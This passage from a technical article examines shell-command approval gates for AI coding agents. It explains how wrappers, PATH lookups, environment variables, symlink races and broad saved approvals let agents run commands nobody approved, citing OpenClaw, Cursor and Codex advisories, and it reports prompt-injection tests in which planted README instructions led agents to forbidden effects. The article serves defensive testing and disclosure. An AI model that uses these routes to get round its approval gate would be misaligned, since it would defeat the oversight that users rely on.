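| Gate from one production agent | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 |
| Language model that judges each command | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 |

No attacks succeeded in 90 runs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 4.1 percent. In a separate test of 250 runs with disguised attacks, again none succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 146 without a gate.

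Most of the drop from 93 to 74 completed tasks came from the tasks that asked for unsupported syntax, which Li included to see how models would recover. The drop also depended heavily on the model. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard tasks, just as they did without a gate, and 56 of 60 harmless tasks overall. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate. A capable model can often rewrite a refused command in a simpler form, so a small accepted language should cause fewer failed tasks as models improve.

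ShellPlan was fast enough to check every command. Its checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for the language model that judged commands remotely.

Recorded work by real agents shows a more practical problem. In 48 recordings from a benchmark of software repairs, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 recordings from an agent called OpenHands, it accepted none of 108. Every command in those recordings began by changing to the project's directory, as in this simplified example:

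```sh
cd /workspace/project && grep -rn TODO .
```

ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`, so it escalated every line that contained it, even if the rest of the line was harmless. The shell normally runs `cd` itself, because a separate program can't change the shell's working directory. To support `cd`, ShellPlan would have to keep track of the directory and use it in every later path check. Li suggests this extension, which would remove the largest cause of unnecessary escalations in the recordings.

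When ShellPlan accepted a command, it usually reproduced Bash's behaviour closely. Li compared ShellPlan's results with Bash's for 343 accepted commands from the software-repair recordings, and they matched byte for byte. Li found the `test=` mismatch in a broader collection, where ShellPlan accepted only 434 of 1,523 commands.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified production agent in place of the agent's built-in shell tool. ShellPlan stopped all five attacks in the read-only test, whereas the agent's own gate had let all five through. But before the model proposed any commands, the agent's start-up code ran a program specified in the repository's configuration. ShellPlan couldn't prevent this because the agent never sent it that command.

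### Checking typed actions instead of shell text

An agent can avoid much of this parsing if the model doesn't write shell commands at all. A tool for deleting files could accept an operation and a path as separate fields, for instance:

```text
operation: delete
path:      /workspace/project/old.txt
```

The gate can check the operation and the path directly, and the tool can carry out the same request, with no quotation marks, wildcards or wrappers to interpret.

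*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that works on such typed actions. The gate checks the operation, its arguments and the files that the paths refer to after following links. After approving an action, it issues a single-use credential that covers the full argument vector and the files involved, so the credential doesn't work for a modified or repeated request.

In Jing's experiment with 65 test payloads, 25 had prohibited effects without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless payloads. The test was small and run by the gate's developer, but it measured what happened on the machine as well as the gate's verdicts.

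Jing's system also accepts ordinary command strings, which a separate component converts into typed actions. That conversion brings back some of the parsing problem. The component treats pipelines, command substitutions and grouped commands as undecidable and doesn't guess what they will do. An agent that needs these constructs still has to use a shell or something like ShellPlan, unless the developer provides typed tools that do the same work.

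Typed actions need consistent definitions too. Jing found that the two components that produced them, one from structured requests and the other from command strings, assigned different roles to the same field. The gate therefore made opposite decisions on the same request, depending on which component had converted it into a typed action.

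## Fixing the program file, environment and directory

An agent can run exactly the argument vector the gate approved and still do something the user didn't expect. `git status` doesn't specify which file named `git` will run, which environment variables it will read, or which directory it will work in, so the gate has to record these as part of the approval.

### Which file `git` refers to

If a command name contains no slash, the shell searches the directories listed in PATH, in order, and runs the first executable file with that name. Suppose an agent is working in `/work/project`, and the repository there contains its own executable file named `git`.

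| Command | PATH | File that runs |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | `/usr/bin:/bin` | `/usr/bin/git` |
| `git status` | `/usr/bin:.:/bin` | `/usr/bin/git` |
| `git status` | `.:/usr/bin:/bin` | `/work/project/git` |
| `./git status` | Any | `/work/project/git` |

The dot in PATH means the current directory. Few people put it first, but development tools often put a project's directories first. For example, activating a Python virtual environment puts the environment's `bin` directory first, and that directory is often inside the repository. An agent that can write files there can add a program that runs instead of the system's version.

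OpenClaw lets owners write an allowlist entry as a bare name or a path pattern. The entry `git` matches only commands that use the bare name, so it doesn't cover `./git` or `/tmp/git`, but it allows whichever file PATH resolves that name to. The entry `/usr/bin/git` allows only that file. One of OpenClaw's example patterns, `~/.local/bin/*`, covers every program in a directory that the user's account can normally write to. If the agent can write there too, any program it adds will already be allowed.

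OpenClaw is stricter about safe bins, the text filters that need no allowlist entry. It accepts them only from `/bin` and `/usr/bin`, regardless of PATH, unless the owner adds other directories.

Codex originally compared the first word of a command literally with its rules, so a rule for `git` didn't match `/usr/bin/git status`. OpenAI's *execpolicy*, a change to Codex's rule checker, added an optional fallback from an absolute path to the rule for the bare name. It also added `host_executable` entries, which restrict the paths that qualify:

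```python
host_executable(
    name = "git",
    paths = ["/opt/homebrew/bin/git", "/usr/bin/git"],
)
```

According to OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy*, Codex first looks for a rule that matches the first word exactly. If it finds none and the fallback is on, it tries the rule for the bare name. With the entry above, the rule for `git` can apply only to the two listed paths. Without an entry for `git`, the rule can apply to any absolute path to a file of that name, including `/work/project/git`. An allow rule for `git` can then let the repository's file run outside the sandbox.

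The next table shows which commands each kind of permission covers. The Codex entries apply when the fallback is on and Codex checks the command text before starting a shell.

| Command | OpenClaw: `git` | OpenClaw: `/usr/bin/git` | Codex: `git`, no `host_executable` entry | Codex: `git`, entry lists only `/usr/bin/git` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status`, where PATH leads to `/usr/bin/git` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
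| `git status`, where PATH leads to `/work/project/git` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| `/usr/bin/git status` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `/work/project/git status` | No | No | Yes | No |

In the second row, `git` matches the rule exactly, so Codex never uses the fallback and the `host_executable` entry doesn't help. Codex also has an optional mode, zsh-fork, that intercepts programs as the shell starts them. *Agent IDE* (Bolin, 2026), a copy of Codex's source code, includes a February change that applies the entries to the intercepted program and its arguments. The shell searches PATH before the interception, so Codex can check the path of the file about to run. According to *core* (bolinfest, 2026), Codex now uses the entries in both the earlier text check and this interception.

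The entries also narrow rules that forbid a program. Without an entry for `rm`, a rule against `rm` covers every absolute path to a file of that name. If the user adds an entry that lists only `/bin/rm`, the rule no longer covers a copy in another directory. A safer design would require a listed path when allowing a command and ignore the list when refusing one.

### The environment and Cursor's built-in commands

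Environment variables can change what a program does even when its file and arguments stay the same. For example:

```sh
export LC_ALL=C
sort names.txt
```

`export` passes the variable to programs that the shell starts later. With this value, `sort` puts all unaccented capital letters before lower-case ones. Other variables can name a program for a tool to start.

`export` is a built-in command, which the shell runs itself without starting another program, so a gate that looks only for executable files can miss it. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, had a defect of this kind, CVE-2026-22708. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) gives an account from Pillar Security, which found the defect. Cursor checked commands against the user's allowlist and also queried a server about whether each command was an executable. The server marked certain built-ins as safe, so Cursor ran them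 without approval even when the allowlist was empty.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use prompt injection to set, change or remove environment variables that affected trusted commands. A later command could then match the allowlist, or get the user's approval, but run in an environment the user hadn't approved. The defect affected Cursor users in Auto-Run mode with the allowlist on, and had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

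Pillar Security reported the defect in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. Since version 2.3, Cursor has asked users to approve any command that the server-side parser can't classify. This blocks the unapproved changes, but as Lisichkin describes it, the fix doesn't tie each approval to a particular environment. If a user approves an `export`, later commands in the same shell can still inherit the variable. Lisichkin recommends considering separate environments for separate agent sessions, and argues that isolation should replace allowlists.

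In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code prompts the user before running a command that sets or unsets PATH, even if the rest of the command is read-only. The same applies to IFS, the variable that lists the characters at which the shell splits expanded text into words.

Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled approvals on paired machines. A caller who had an approval's identifier could reuse the approved request with different environment variables. Most ordinary single-user setups didn't rely on this approval path. OpenClaw now rejects a request if its environment overrides have changed since approval. For shell wrappers, it also limits these overrides to a short list of variables for language, terminal type and colour.

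An agent could instead start every command with a fixed, minimal environment, much as `sudo` does by default. This would make PATH predictable and remove unexpected variables, but some builds and tests would fail until the user added the variables they need.

### Why changing directory can change the code

The same `git` or `npm` command can run different code depending on the working directory. Git, for example, reads settings from the repository it is in and can run the repository's hooks, scripts that run at certain points, such as before a commit.

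Claude Code treats `cd` into a directory inside the project as read-only, so `cd packages/api && ls` runs without a prompt. It also treats some `git` commands as read-only, but asks the user when a command combines the two:

```sh
cd vendor/library && git status
```

Claude Code prompts the user when a command uses `cd` and then runs `git`, unless `cd` leads to the current directory. Anthropic explains that running `git` in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks. The prompt lets the user notice the change of directory, but they would have to inspect the repository's hooks and settings to find out what Git might run.

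### Changes between approval and execution

Even if a gate checks the right file and directory, somebody can replace them before the command runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. By default, OpenClaw waits up to 30 minutes for a person to answer, which leaves plenty of time for another process to change the file or directory.

Suppose that a person approves `rm notes.txt` in `/work/current`, which is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location:

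```text
At approval:   /work/current -> /work/draft
At execution:  /work/current -> /work/final
```

The approved command would have deleted `/work/draft/notes.txt`, but it deletes `/work/final/notes.txt`. The command text, argument vector and directory name haven't changed.

OpenClaw's first repair for this problem was incomplete. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25474 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), version 2026.2.25 began rejecting working directories that were themselves links. But a link could also appear earlier in the path. In `/work/current/src`, `src` can be an ordinary directory while `current` is a link. Version 2026.2.26 fixed this by rejecting changeable links among the parent directories and storing an unchangeable plan at approval time, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). NVD classifies the second defect as a time-of-check to time-of-use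 weakness.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-31997* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's approvals for paired machines didn't record which file a bare name such as `tr` referred to. If PATH led to a different file after approval, OpenClaw could run that file instead. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) rates the defect's severity 8.7 out of 10. Version 2026.3.1 fixed it by storing the program's path after following any links.

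A script's contents can change while its real path stays the same. Vulners' *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* describes how a caller could get approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new version under the old approval. OpenClaw's protection against this initially missed some programs that run scripts. Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* names `tsx` and `jiti`, and reports that versions before 2026.3.11 didn't tie approvals to the files these programs ran. As with wrappers, the protection depended on recognising what a program does with its arguments.

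OpenClaw now records a program's real path and checks it again before launch. It refuses to launch the program if a new file appears earlier in PATH, even if the approved file is still in place. If the program file is writable, OpenClaw also compares a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, because somebody could overwrite the program without changing its path.

Checking the program file again just before launch shortens the time in which somebody could replace it from minutes to a brief moment. If the check and the launch each look up the path, somebody could still replace the file between the two. Software can avoid the second lookup by opening the file, checking the open file, and then running that same open file. Replacing a link then no longer affects which file runs, although another process might still edit the file's contents.

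Claude Code makes a check of this kind when its own file tools open a file. If a path contains a link, an allow rule has to match both the requested path and the file it leads to, while a deny rule applies if either matches. When a tool opens the approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location, which detects a link changed during the prompt. With a shell command such as `cat notes.txt`, `cat` opens the file, so Claude Code can't make the same check at that point.

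### What OpenClaw's approvals cover

An approval should cover everything that determines what the command does: the arguments, program file, directory, environment, user account and any script contents. The table below compares this list with OpenClaw's current documentation for commands that a person approves.

| Part of the command | What OpenClaw records or checks | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
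| Arguments | The exact argument vector | Data files named in the arguments can change |
| Program file | The real path, plus a content hash if the file is writable | OpenClaw doesn't track every program inside a shell wrapper while a paired machine waits for approval |
| Directory | The working directory | Settings and other files in the directory can change |
| Environment | The environment context, including overrides in the request | A login shell can load startup files that OpenClaw doesn't check |
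| User account | No separate check described | `sudo` can switch accounts according to its own configuration |
| Script contents | One local script file | The script can load other files |

For the user account, OpenClaw relies on running the command under the account of its own process on that machine.

The gap for shell wrappers affects only the programs inside them. OpenClaw starts checking the identity of those programs' files only when the approved command reaches the paired machine's own policy check, so it can't detect a file replaced earlier, during the wait for approval. On the machine that runs its central server, OpenClaw records the programs before asking the person for approval.

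OpenClaw describes its script protection as best-effort. It can trace common forms of `npx` and `pnpm exec` to a single local script, but a package script such as `npm test` may run many files. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file for such a command, it won't run the command on a person's approval alone. This avoids promising protection that checking a single file can't provide, but it also blocks a command that many developers run every day. For these commands, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox or a separate machine, or an explicit allowlist entry or full mode if the owner accepts the wider access. An owner who chooses full mode to run `npm test` gives up much more control than that command requires.

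## Saving an approval without widening it

A person who has approved the same test command twenty times will want the agent to stop asking. Claude Code and OpenClaw both let the person save the approval. A saved approval covers later commands as well as the one the person has just seen, so the gate needs a rule for which later commands qualify. If the rule is too broad, the extra commands run without a prompt, and the person may never notice.

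To save an approval, a gate splits the command line into individual commands, unwraps each one, and stores a rule listing the words that a later command must share with it. The choice of words determines how much the person has approved.

### What one answer can grant

Suppose a person approves `timeout 30 npm test` and saves the approval. The next table compares four rules the gate could store. It assumes that the gate matches the `timeout` rule and the full-command rule against the words as written, and removes `timeout` before applying the other two.

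| Later command | Rule stores `timeout` | Rule stores `npm` | Rule stores `npm test` and any further arguments | Rule stores the full command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `timeout 60 npm test` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| `npm test` | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| `npm publish` | Ask | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| `timeout 30 rm -rf build` | Allow | Ask | Ask | Ask |

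The `timeout` rule is the worst of the four. It allows every program the user can run, because `timeout` can start any of them, yet a plain `npm test` still triggers a prompt. The `npm` rule is narrower but includes `npm publish`, which uploads the project to a package registry. The rule for the full command allows the least, but it triggers a new prompt whenever the model picks a different time limit.

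Claude Code uses the third kind of rule here. In Anthropic's example of a prompt for `npm test`, the option that saves the approval is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The pattern matches `npm test` with or without further arguments. Those arguments can reach the project's own test program, which might have an option that writes a report to a file. This rule therefore also allows a little more than the person saw.

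### One fault in OpenClaw, repaired wrapper by wrapper

When a person approved a wrapped command with "allow always", OpenClaw used to store the wrapper rather than the program inside it. OSV's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* (2026) describes how, after a harmless command was approved this way, the same wrapper could start a different program without a prompt. An attacker didn't necessarily have to obtain the first approval, because ordinary work could already have produced the rule. The developers changed the saving code to store the inner program's path for `env`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf` and `timeout`, and to fail closed when it couldn't safely unwrap a command.

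The repair didn't cover BusyBox or Toybox. Each is a multiplexer, a single executable file that contains many small utilities and runs the one named in its first argument, so `busybox ls` lists files and `busybox sh -c '...'` starts a shell. GCVE's *OpenClaw's exec allow-always can be bypassed via unrecognized multiplexer shell wrappers* (2026) reports that OpenClaw treated both as ordinary programs and saved their paths. Approving one `busybox sh -c` command could then allow any later code passed to the same shell.

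Multiplexers cause another problem for gates that save paths. On some systems, `/bin/ls` is a link to `/bin/busybox`, which runs a different applet depending on the name used to call it. If a gate follows the link and stores only the final path, approving `ls` also approves every other applet, including the shell. The gate has to store the applet's name as well.

The next omission was `time`, which runs a command and reports how long it took. Bash has a built-in `time` keyword, but many systems also have a separate program at `/usr/bin/time`. According to OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.22* (2026), OpenClaw didn't unwrap the separate program, so an attacker could reuse an approval to run a different inner command.

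The next case was `script`, which records a terminal session in a file. On macOS, it can take a program to run during the recording as an argument, while the usual Linux version takes a string of shell code after `-c`. OSV lists the two source files with the flaw, both of which contain code for recognising wrappers. The fix made that code unwrap `script` too.

The same release fixed a variant with two layers, in which a wrapper ran a second program that in turn started the intended one. OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.28* (2026) calls these second programs "carriers" because they carry the command to run in their own arguments. OpenClaw could save the carrier instead of the program it started. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32077 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), the developers made the saving code reject carriers as targets. This is simpler than unwrapping them because the gate doesn't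 have to find the inner program, but it still has to recognise carriers.

Two later defects show that the repairs were incomplete. In April, the GitHub Advisory Database reported that BusyBox and Toybox could still obscure which applet would run, which weakened the link between an approval and the command. The affected versions begin with 2026.2.23, the release that contained the first multiplexer repair. The developers then treated both programs as opaque and made the gate fail closed when it couldn't safely tie an approval to an applet.

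In July, OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.6.9 Authorization Bypass via flock wrapper* (2026) described how to bypass lasting approvals using the file-locking wrapper `flock`. OpenClaw's documentation now lists `flock` among the wrappers for which OpenClaw saves the inner program.

| Program | First fixed version | Date of the record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `env`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `timeout` | 2026.2.22 | March 2 |
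| `busybox`, `toybox` | 2026.2.23 | March 2 |
| `time` | 2026.3.22 | April 10 |
| `script` | 2026.3.28 | March 31 |
| Carriers | 2026.3.28 | April 28 |
| `busybox`, `toybox` again | 2026.4.12 | April 17 |
| `flock` | 2026.6.9 | July 13 |

This pattern is hard to see in the public records because they classify closely related defects differently. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.23* lists the first multiplexer defect under CWE-184 (incomplete list of disallowed inputs), which describes the underlying mistake well. The records for `time` and `flock` use CWE-706 (incorrectly resolved names). The record for `script` uses CWE-385 (covert timing channels), which looks like a clerical error. A search for CWE-184 would therefore miss most of the sequence.

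### Why a list of wrappers fails open

As long as the gate only compares commands with existing rules, failing to recognize a wrapper such as `flock` usually just causes an unnecessary question. But if the person answers that question with "always allow", the gate saves a rule that allows everything `flock` can start.

A launcher is any program that can start another one, even if that is not its main job. A gate that saves program paths is exposed through any launcher missing from its list of recognised launchers. Repairs such as those for `time` and `script` extended that list, but new software can add more launchers to the machine at any time.

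The code that saved approvals assumed that any program missing from its list of launchers starts no other program. This is a closed-world assumption, which in logic means treating every statement that isn't known to be true as false. Suwansathit and colleagues use the term for OpenClaw's reliance on command text, and they give multiplexers as one counterexample.

The gate could remove this exposure by reversing the default. It would keep a list of programs whose paths it may save, and offer only a one-time approval for anything else. A launcher missing from that list would cause extra prompts instead of a broad rule.

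### Saving exact commands

A developer could object that no gate can recognise every launcher, so no saving rule can be safe. The premise is correct. A user can write a new launcher in two lines, such as this script, which runs whatever command it receives and discards the output:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
"$@" > /dev/null
```

A user might write a wrapper script named `quiet`, so that `quiet npm test` runs the tests silently. No vendor's list of wrappers will include this script. If the gate saves an approval for the path of `quiet`, the agent can use the script to run any program on the machine without further approval.

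The conclusion doesn't follow, because the gate can save the exact argument vector instead. An entry for `quiet npm test` doesn't match `quiet rm -rf build`, even if the gate doesn't recognise `quiet` as a launcher. A path rule for an unrecognised launcher allows every command the launcher can run, while an exact rule allows only one argument vector, whatever is missing from *K*.

OpenClaw moved to exact rules in version 2026.8.1. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an approval saved from a prompt now matches only the same arguments in the same working directory, and the button reads "Always allow here". A stored entry contains fields like these:

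```text
pattern:     ~/path/to/**/bin/rg
argPattern:  sha256:argv:...
source:      allow-always
```

The second field holds a hash of the argument vector. Saved entries keep the boundaries between arguments, so they avoid the ambiguity of handwritten patterns, where OpenClaw joins the arguments with spaces. The drawback is that an owner reviewing the list can see that some use of `rg` is allowed but can't read the approved arguments.

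Fixing the code that saves rules doesn't fix the rules already saved, so OpenClaw deactivated all entries generated before 2026.8.1, and its update command deletes them. Owners have to approve those commands again. Rules that owners wrote by hand stay as they were, including those that allow a program with any arguments.

Exact rules only partly answer the objection, because the same command can do different things at different times, as `npm test` does after somebody edits the project's test files. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes warn that opaque wrappers and commands that can launch something else may cause a new prompt. For programs that take their instructions from elsewhere, the gate has to not save the approval, check the files involved, or rely on a sandbox.

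OpenClaw has a strict setting, off by default, for code written directly in a command's arguments, such as `python3 -c '...'`. If an owner turns it on, choosing "allow always" for such a command doesn't create a new allowlist entry.

The main drawback of exact rules is repeated approval prompts. Exact rules work well for tests and builds, which an agent runs in the same form many times. They help much less with searches, because approving `rg TODO` doesn't cover `rg FIXME`. An owner who tires of the prompts may write a broad rule by hand that allows more than a carefully limited saved rule would have.

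A gate could reduce the repetition by saving broader rules only for programs whose arguments it can check. The following pseudocode uses the result of the earlier unwrapping loop:

```text
save_approval(argv, directory):
    target = find_command(argv)

    if target is BLOCK or SHELL:
        save nothing
    else if target's program has an argument specification:
        save the program, limited to that specification
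    else:
        save the exact argument vector and directory
```

If the gate has a specification for `rg` that excludes `--pre`, approving one search could cover other searches. An unknown launcher such as `quiet` has no specification, so it reaches the last branch and gets an exact rule. The gate therefore needs detailed specifications only for programs where an approval covers more than the command the person saw.

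Exact rules suit scheduled jobs, which repeat the same command and often run when nobody is watching. For jobs on the machine that runs its central server, OpenClaw saves what it calls a standing grant. The grant covers one agent, one job and one operation, and OpenClaw asks again if the command text, directory or environment differs by even a single byte. Changing what the job does ends the grant, even if somebody later restores the old definition, but pausing the job does not. Owners can see how often the job has used a grant and can revoke it. Grants don't expire by default, but an owner can set new ones to expire after a number of days.

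### Claude Code's limits on saved rules

Claude Code saves patterns instead of exact commands, so its protection depends more on what the person sees before accepting. According to Anthropic's documentation, it offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. Otherwise, the person can approve the command once or write a rule by hand.

This restriction also helps with launchers that the developers forgot. If an option showed `devbox run *`, for instance, the user could notice that it covers far more than the test command on the screen. OpenClaw's earlier design stored a path but labeled the option "allow always", so the user couldn't tell from the label what OpenClaw would always allow. Users still have to understand the pattern, though, and many may not know that `devbox run` starts whatever command follows it.

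This protection fails if the approval prompt hides part of the command. In July, GitLab described how OpenClaw could shorten a very long command in the prompt but run all of it, so a person could read a harmless beginning and approve the rest without seeing it. A lasting approval would be worse than a single one, because the person would have agreed to repeated runs of the part they never saw.

For a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. If a person approves `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is read-only and needs no permission. The new rule matches `npm test` whatever comes before the `&&`. A rule for the whole line would rarely match again, since the model might run the two commands separately next time.

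Splitting the line can also lose a condition that mattered to the person. Consider this command:

```sh
npm test && git push
```

Suppose a person approves `npm test && git push`, which pushes only if the tests pass. If the gate saves separate rules for `npm test` and `git push`, the agent can later push without running the tests, because neither rule records that condition. To keep the condition, the person can approve the full command each time without saving a rule, or put both steps in a script that the agent can't edit and allow only that script.

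Claude Code's saved command rules also apply more widely than OpenClaw's. Claude Code normally stores them at the root of the Git repository and uses them in later sessions anywhere in that repository. If a repository has several packages, a rule allowing `npm test` that was saved while testing one package also covers the others, even though each may define a different test script. OpenClaw's directory limit would require a separate approval for each package. Claude Code's permission to edit files, by contrast, expires at the end of the session.

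Saving a rule can change the meaning of ordinary characters too. A folder might be named `[draft]`, but in Claude Code's file patterns, `[draft]` matches any one of the letters between the brackets. When a person permanently approves a file path, Claude Code escapes such characters so that the rule matches only that path, but it doesn't escape them in rules that people write themselves.

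## Testing a command gate and containing what it misses

A published advisory usually describes one defect that somebody happened to find. To learn how often a gate fails, an auditor can use differential testing, which means giving the same input to two systems that should agree, in this case the gate and a real shell, and looking for disagreements.

### Comparing the verdict with the effect

The auditor first writes down which effects the policy forbids, such as changing any file or starting a program that isn't on the allowlist, and then translates the policy into the gate's rule format. The auditor checks each command with the gate and runs the same command in Bash inside a container, where it can't damage anything that matters.

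```text
test(command, policy):
    verdict = the unmodified gate's answer for command

    reset the container
    run command in Bash
    effects = programs started and files changed
    harmful = policy forbids at least one of the effects

    if harmful and verdict is ALLOW:
        return VIOLATION
    if harmful:
        return CAUGHT
    if verdict is ALLOW:
        return CORRECT
    return UNNECESSARY_QUESTION
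```

Suppose a read-only policy permits `uniq`, and the gate checks program names but not arguments. The gate also prompts the user about any variable it doesn't recognise.

| Command | Verdict | Forbidden effect in the container | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `uniq names.txt` | Allow | None | Correct |
| `uniq names.txt unique.txt` | Allow | Creates `unique.txt` | Violation |
| `FOO=bar uniq names.txt` | Ask | None | Unnecessary question |
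| `rm names.txt` | Ask | Starts `rm` and deletes a file | Caught |

The auditor has to use the vendor's own gate code, because a reimplementation would have different defects. The auditor should also judge commands by their effects, since many strings that look dangerous do nothing. They may contain a syntax error or name a file that doesn't exist.

Li's ParseGap runs commands in a container with no network connection and resets the workspace before every run. The Linux tool `strace` records each program that starts. ParseGap also compares two directories outside the workspace before and after the run, and hashes every file in the workspace. Li assembled 4,546 candidate attacks and dropped 372 of them because they had no forbidden effect when Bash ran them. Allowing those 372 would not have been dangerous, so refusing them would have prevented nothing.

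ParseGap doesn't count reading files outside the workspace as a violation, so a gate with a perfect score might still let an agent read a private key. An auditor who cares about secrets would need to record which files each command opens.

### Where the gate and the machine disagree

Li labels each violation by the place where the disagreement arises:

- **Parsing:** the gate and Bash find different commands or different words in the text. OpenClaw's line-continuation defect was of this kind.
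- **Program behaviour:** the gate and Bash agree on the words, but an argument, a variable assignment or a redirection causes the forbidden effect. `uniq` with two file names is an example.
- **Confinement:** the effect occurs under the sandbox setting that the gate selects, but not under the setting that the user chose. To detect this, the auditor runs the command under both settings.

A violation can have more than one label, and each label calls for a different repair. For example, an argument specification can stop `uniq` from writing a file, but a better parser can't, and neither can replace a missing sandbox. Some faults fit none of the labels, such as a gate that applies its rules in the wrong order.

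### Results on eight production agents

Li found 17 root causes across the eight agents, after merging variants that used the same decision path.

| Root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate and Bash parsed the command differently | 7 |
| The gate missed the effect of an argument, variable or redirection | 5 |
| The sandbox or the check for dangerous commands had a gap | 2 |
| One permission decision wrongly overrode another | 1 |
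| The agent was permissive by default when running unattended | 2 |

Li counts the two permissive defaults separately from the 15 defects, because an agent that follows its documented default isn't breaking its own rules.

One of Li's test sets replays 33 attack commands from published advisories. The eight gates allowed between 2 and 21 of them. The attack commands in old advisories are therefore an easy first test for any new gate, even if the advisories concern another product.

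The type of policy also made a large difference. Li tested 968 attack commands under a read-only allowlist, and again under a policy that combined a broad allowlist with a list of forbidden programs. Two gates gave the same results under both policies. The other six allowed more attacks under the second policy, and one allowed 87.0 percent of them, up from 43.3 percent. Part of the increase may come from effects that the second policy permits, since Li scored both policies against the effects that the read-only policy forbids.

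A gate may approve a command that the agent never runs, because the model might refuse or another part of the agent might intervene. Li therefore ran the unmodified agents with two language models. Seven agents had rules that should have prevented the tested effects. The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 runs with gpt-5.6-luna and in 24 of 33 with deepseek-v4.1-flash. The eighth agent ran only in its permissive default mode. Li also ran 56 control trials to confirm that the agents were enforcing their rules, and all gave the expected result.

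The gates account for little of the lower number. In six of the nine deepseek-v4.1-flash runs without a forbidden effect, the model never issued a shell command. In two more, it put the command inside a wrapper of its own, which triggered an approval request. The gate blocked the intended command in only one run, and the same check accounts for the single failure on gpt-5.6-luna. A more compliant model would remove most of the difference.

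These trials directly prompted the model to run the test commands, so they show that the effects can occur, but not how often real attackers would cause them. In a smaller test on two of the agents, Li put the instructions in the project's README file instead. The attacks succeeded in all nine runs with gpt-5.6-luna and in three of nine with deepseek-v4.1-flash.

The results also apply only to particular versions from November 2026, running on Linux with Bash 5.2. Li left out closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Li also designed ShellPlan, the defence that performs best in these tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

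Li reported the defects privately to the vendors on November 22, 2026, with a 90-day disclosure period that runs until February 20, 2027. Two of the eight projects had already stopped development and archived their code. Anyone who relies on one of these agents should rerun such tests on their installed version, because a fix for one gap can open another, as several of OpenClaw's fixes did.

### Tests for everyday development

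Developers also need tests that run in seconds after every change. A fixture is a file of test inputs with the expected answers. OpenClaw (2026) keeps two for its gate. Each case in the first contains a command string, the programs that the parser should find in it, and whether the analysis should succeed at all. Each case in the second contains an argument vector and the program that should remain after unwrapping. A case in that format could look like this:

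```json
{
  "id": "env-without-options",
  "argv": ["env", "tr", "a", "b"],
  "expectedRawExecutable": "tr"
}
```

OpenClaw's macOS app has its own command validator, written in Swift. Its tests read a shared fixture that lists whether each command is valid and what text the app should display (OpenClaw test code, 2026). If a change to the Swift validator makes it disagree with the shared cases, the test fails. Without shared cases, two implementations of the same check can diverge, and an approval could then mean different things on different machines. According to OSV, the February fix for `env -S` came with regression tests and parity fixtures.

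Fixtures can only test what their authors expected. OpenClaw's older `env` tests, for example, required the gate to ignore variable assignments. Two parsers can also misread Bash in the same way. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by running the same cases through a real shell. They can also record the words the agent passes to the operating system, as OpenClaw's `env` tests do.

Users can test their own rules as well. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule, as OpenAI explains. The following rule contains a mistake:

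```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["sort"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["sort names.txt"],
    not_match = ["sort -o result.txt names.txt"],
)
```

The user wants to allow sorting but not writing to a file. The pattern matches every command that starts with `sort`, including the one under `not_match`, so the check fails before the rule takes effect. The user can then choose `prompt` instead of `allow`. The check only helps if the user thinks to include an example with `-o`.

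Codex also has a command, `codex execpolicy check`, that prints the strictest decision for a given command and the rules that matched it. A team could run it on a list of past commands whenever someone edits the rules. Like the examples inside a rule, it tests how the rules match a command, not what the command does when it runs.

### Turning error rates into prompts

A gate makes a mistake when it escalates a harmless command or when it over-allows, which means letting through a command whose effects the policy forbids. It is easy to make either mistake rarer by making the other more common, so an auditor has to report how often each occurs for the same policy and the same commands.

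Li ran the production agents on the same commands used to test ShellPlan: 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 others. The table converts the escalation rates into the number of prompts a person would see per 200 harmless commands.

| Gate | Harmless commands escalated, out of 161 | Prompts per 200 harmless commands | Over-allows, out of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellPlan | 12 (7.45%) | 15 | 0 |
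| Production agent A | 28 (17.39%) | 35 | 2 |
| Production agent B | 37 (22.98%) | 46 | 2 |
| Production agent C | 18 (11.18%) | 22 | 18 |
| Four other production agents | 3 to 6 (1.86% to 3.73%) | 4 to 7 | 12 to 53 |

The remaining agent's standard check couldn't apply the same policy. It escalated none of the 161 harmless commands and allowed 219 of the other 316.

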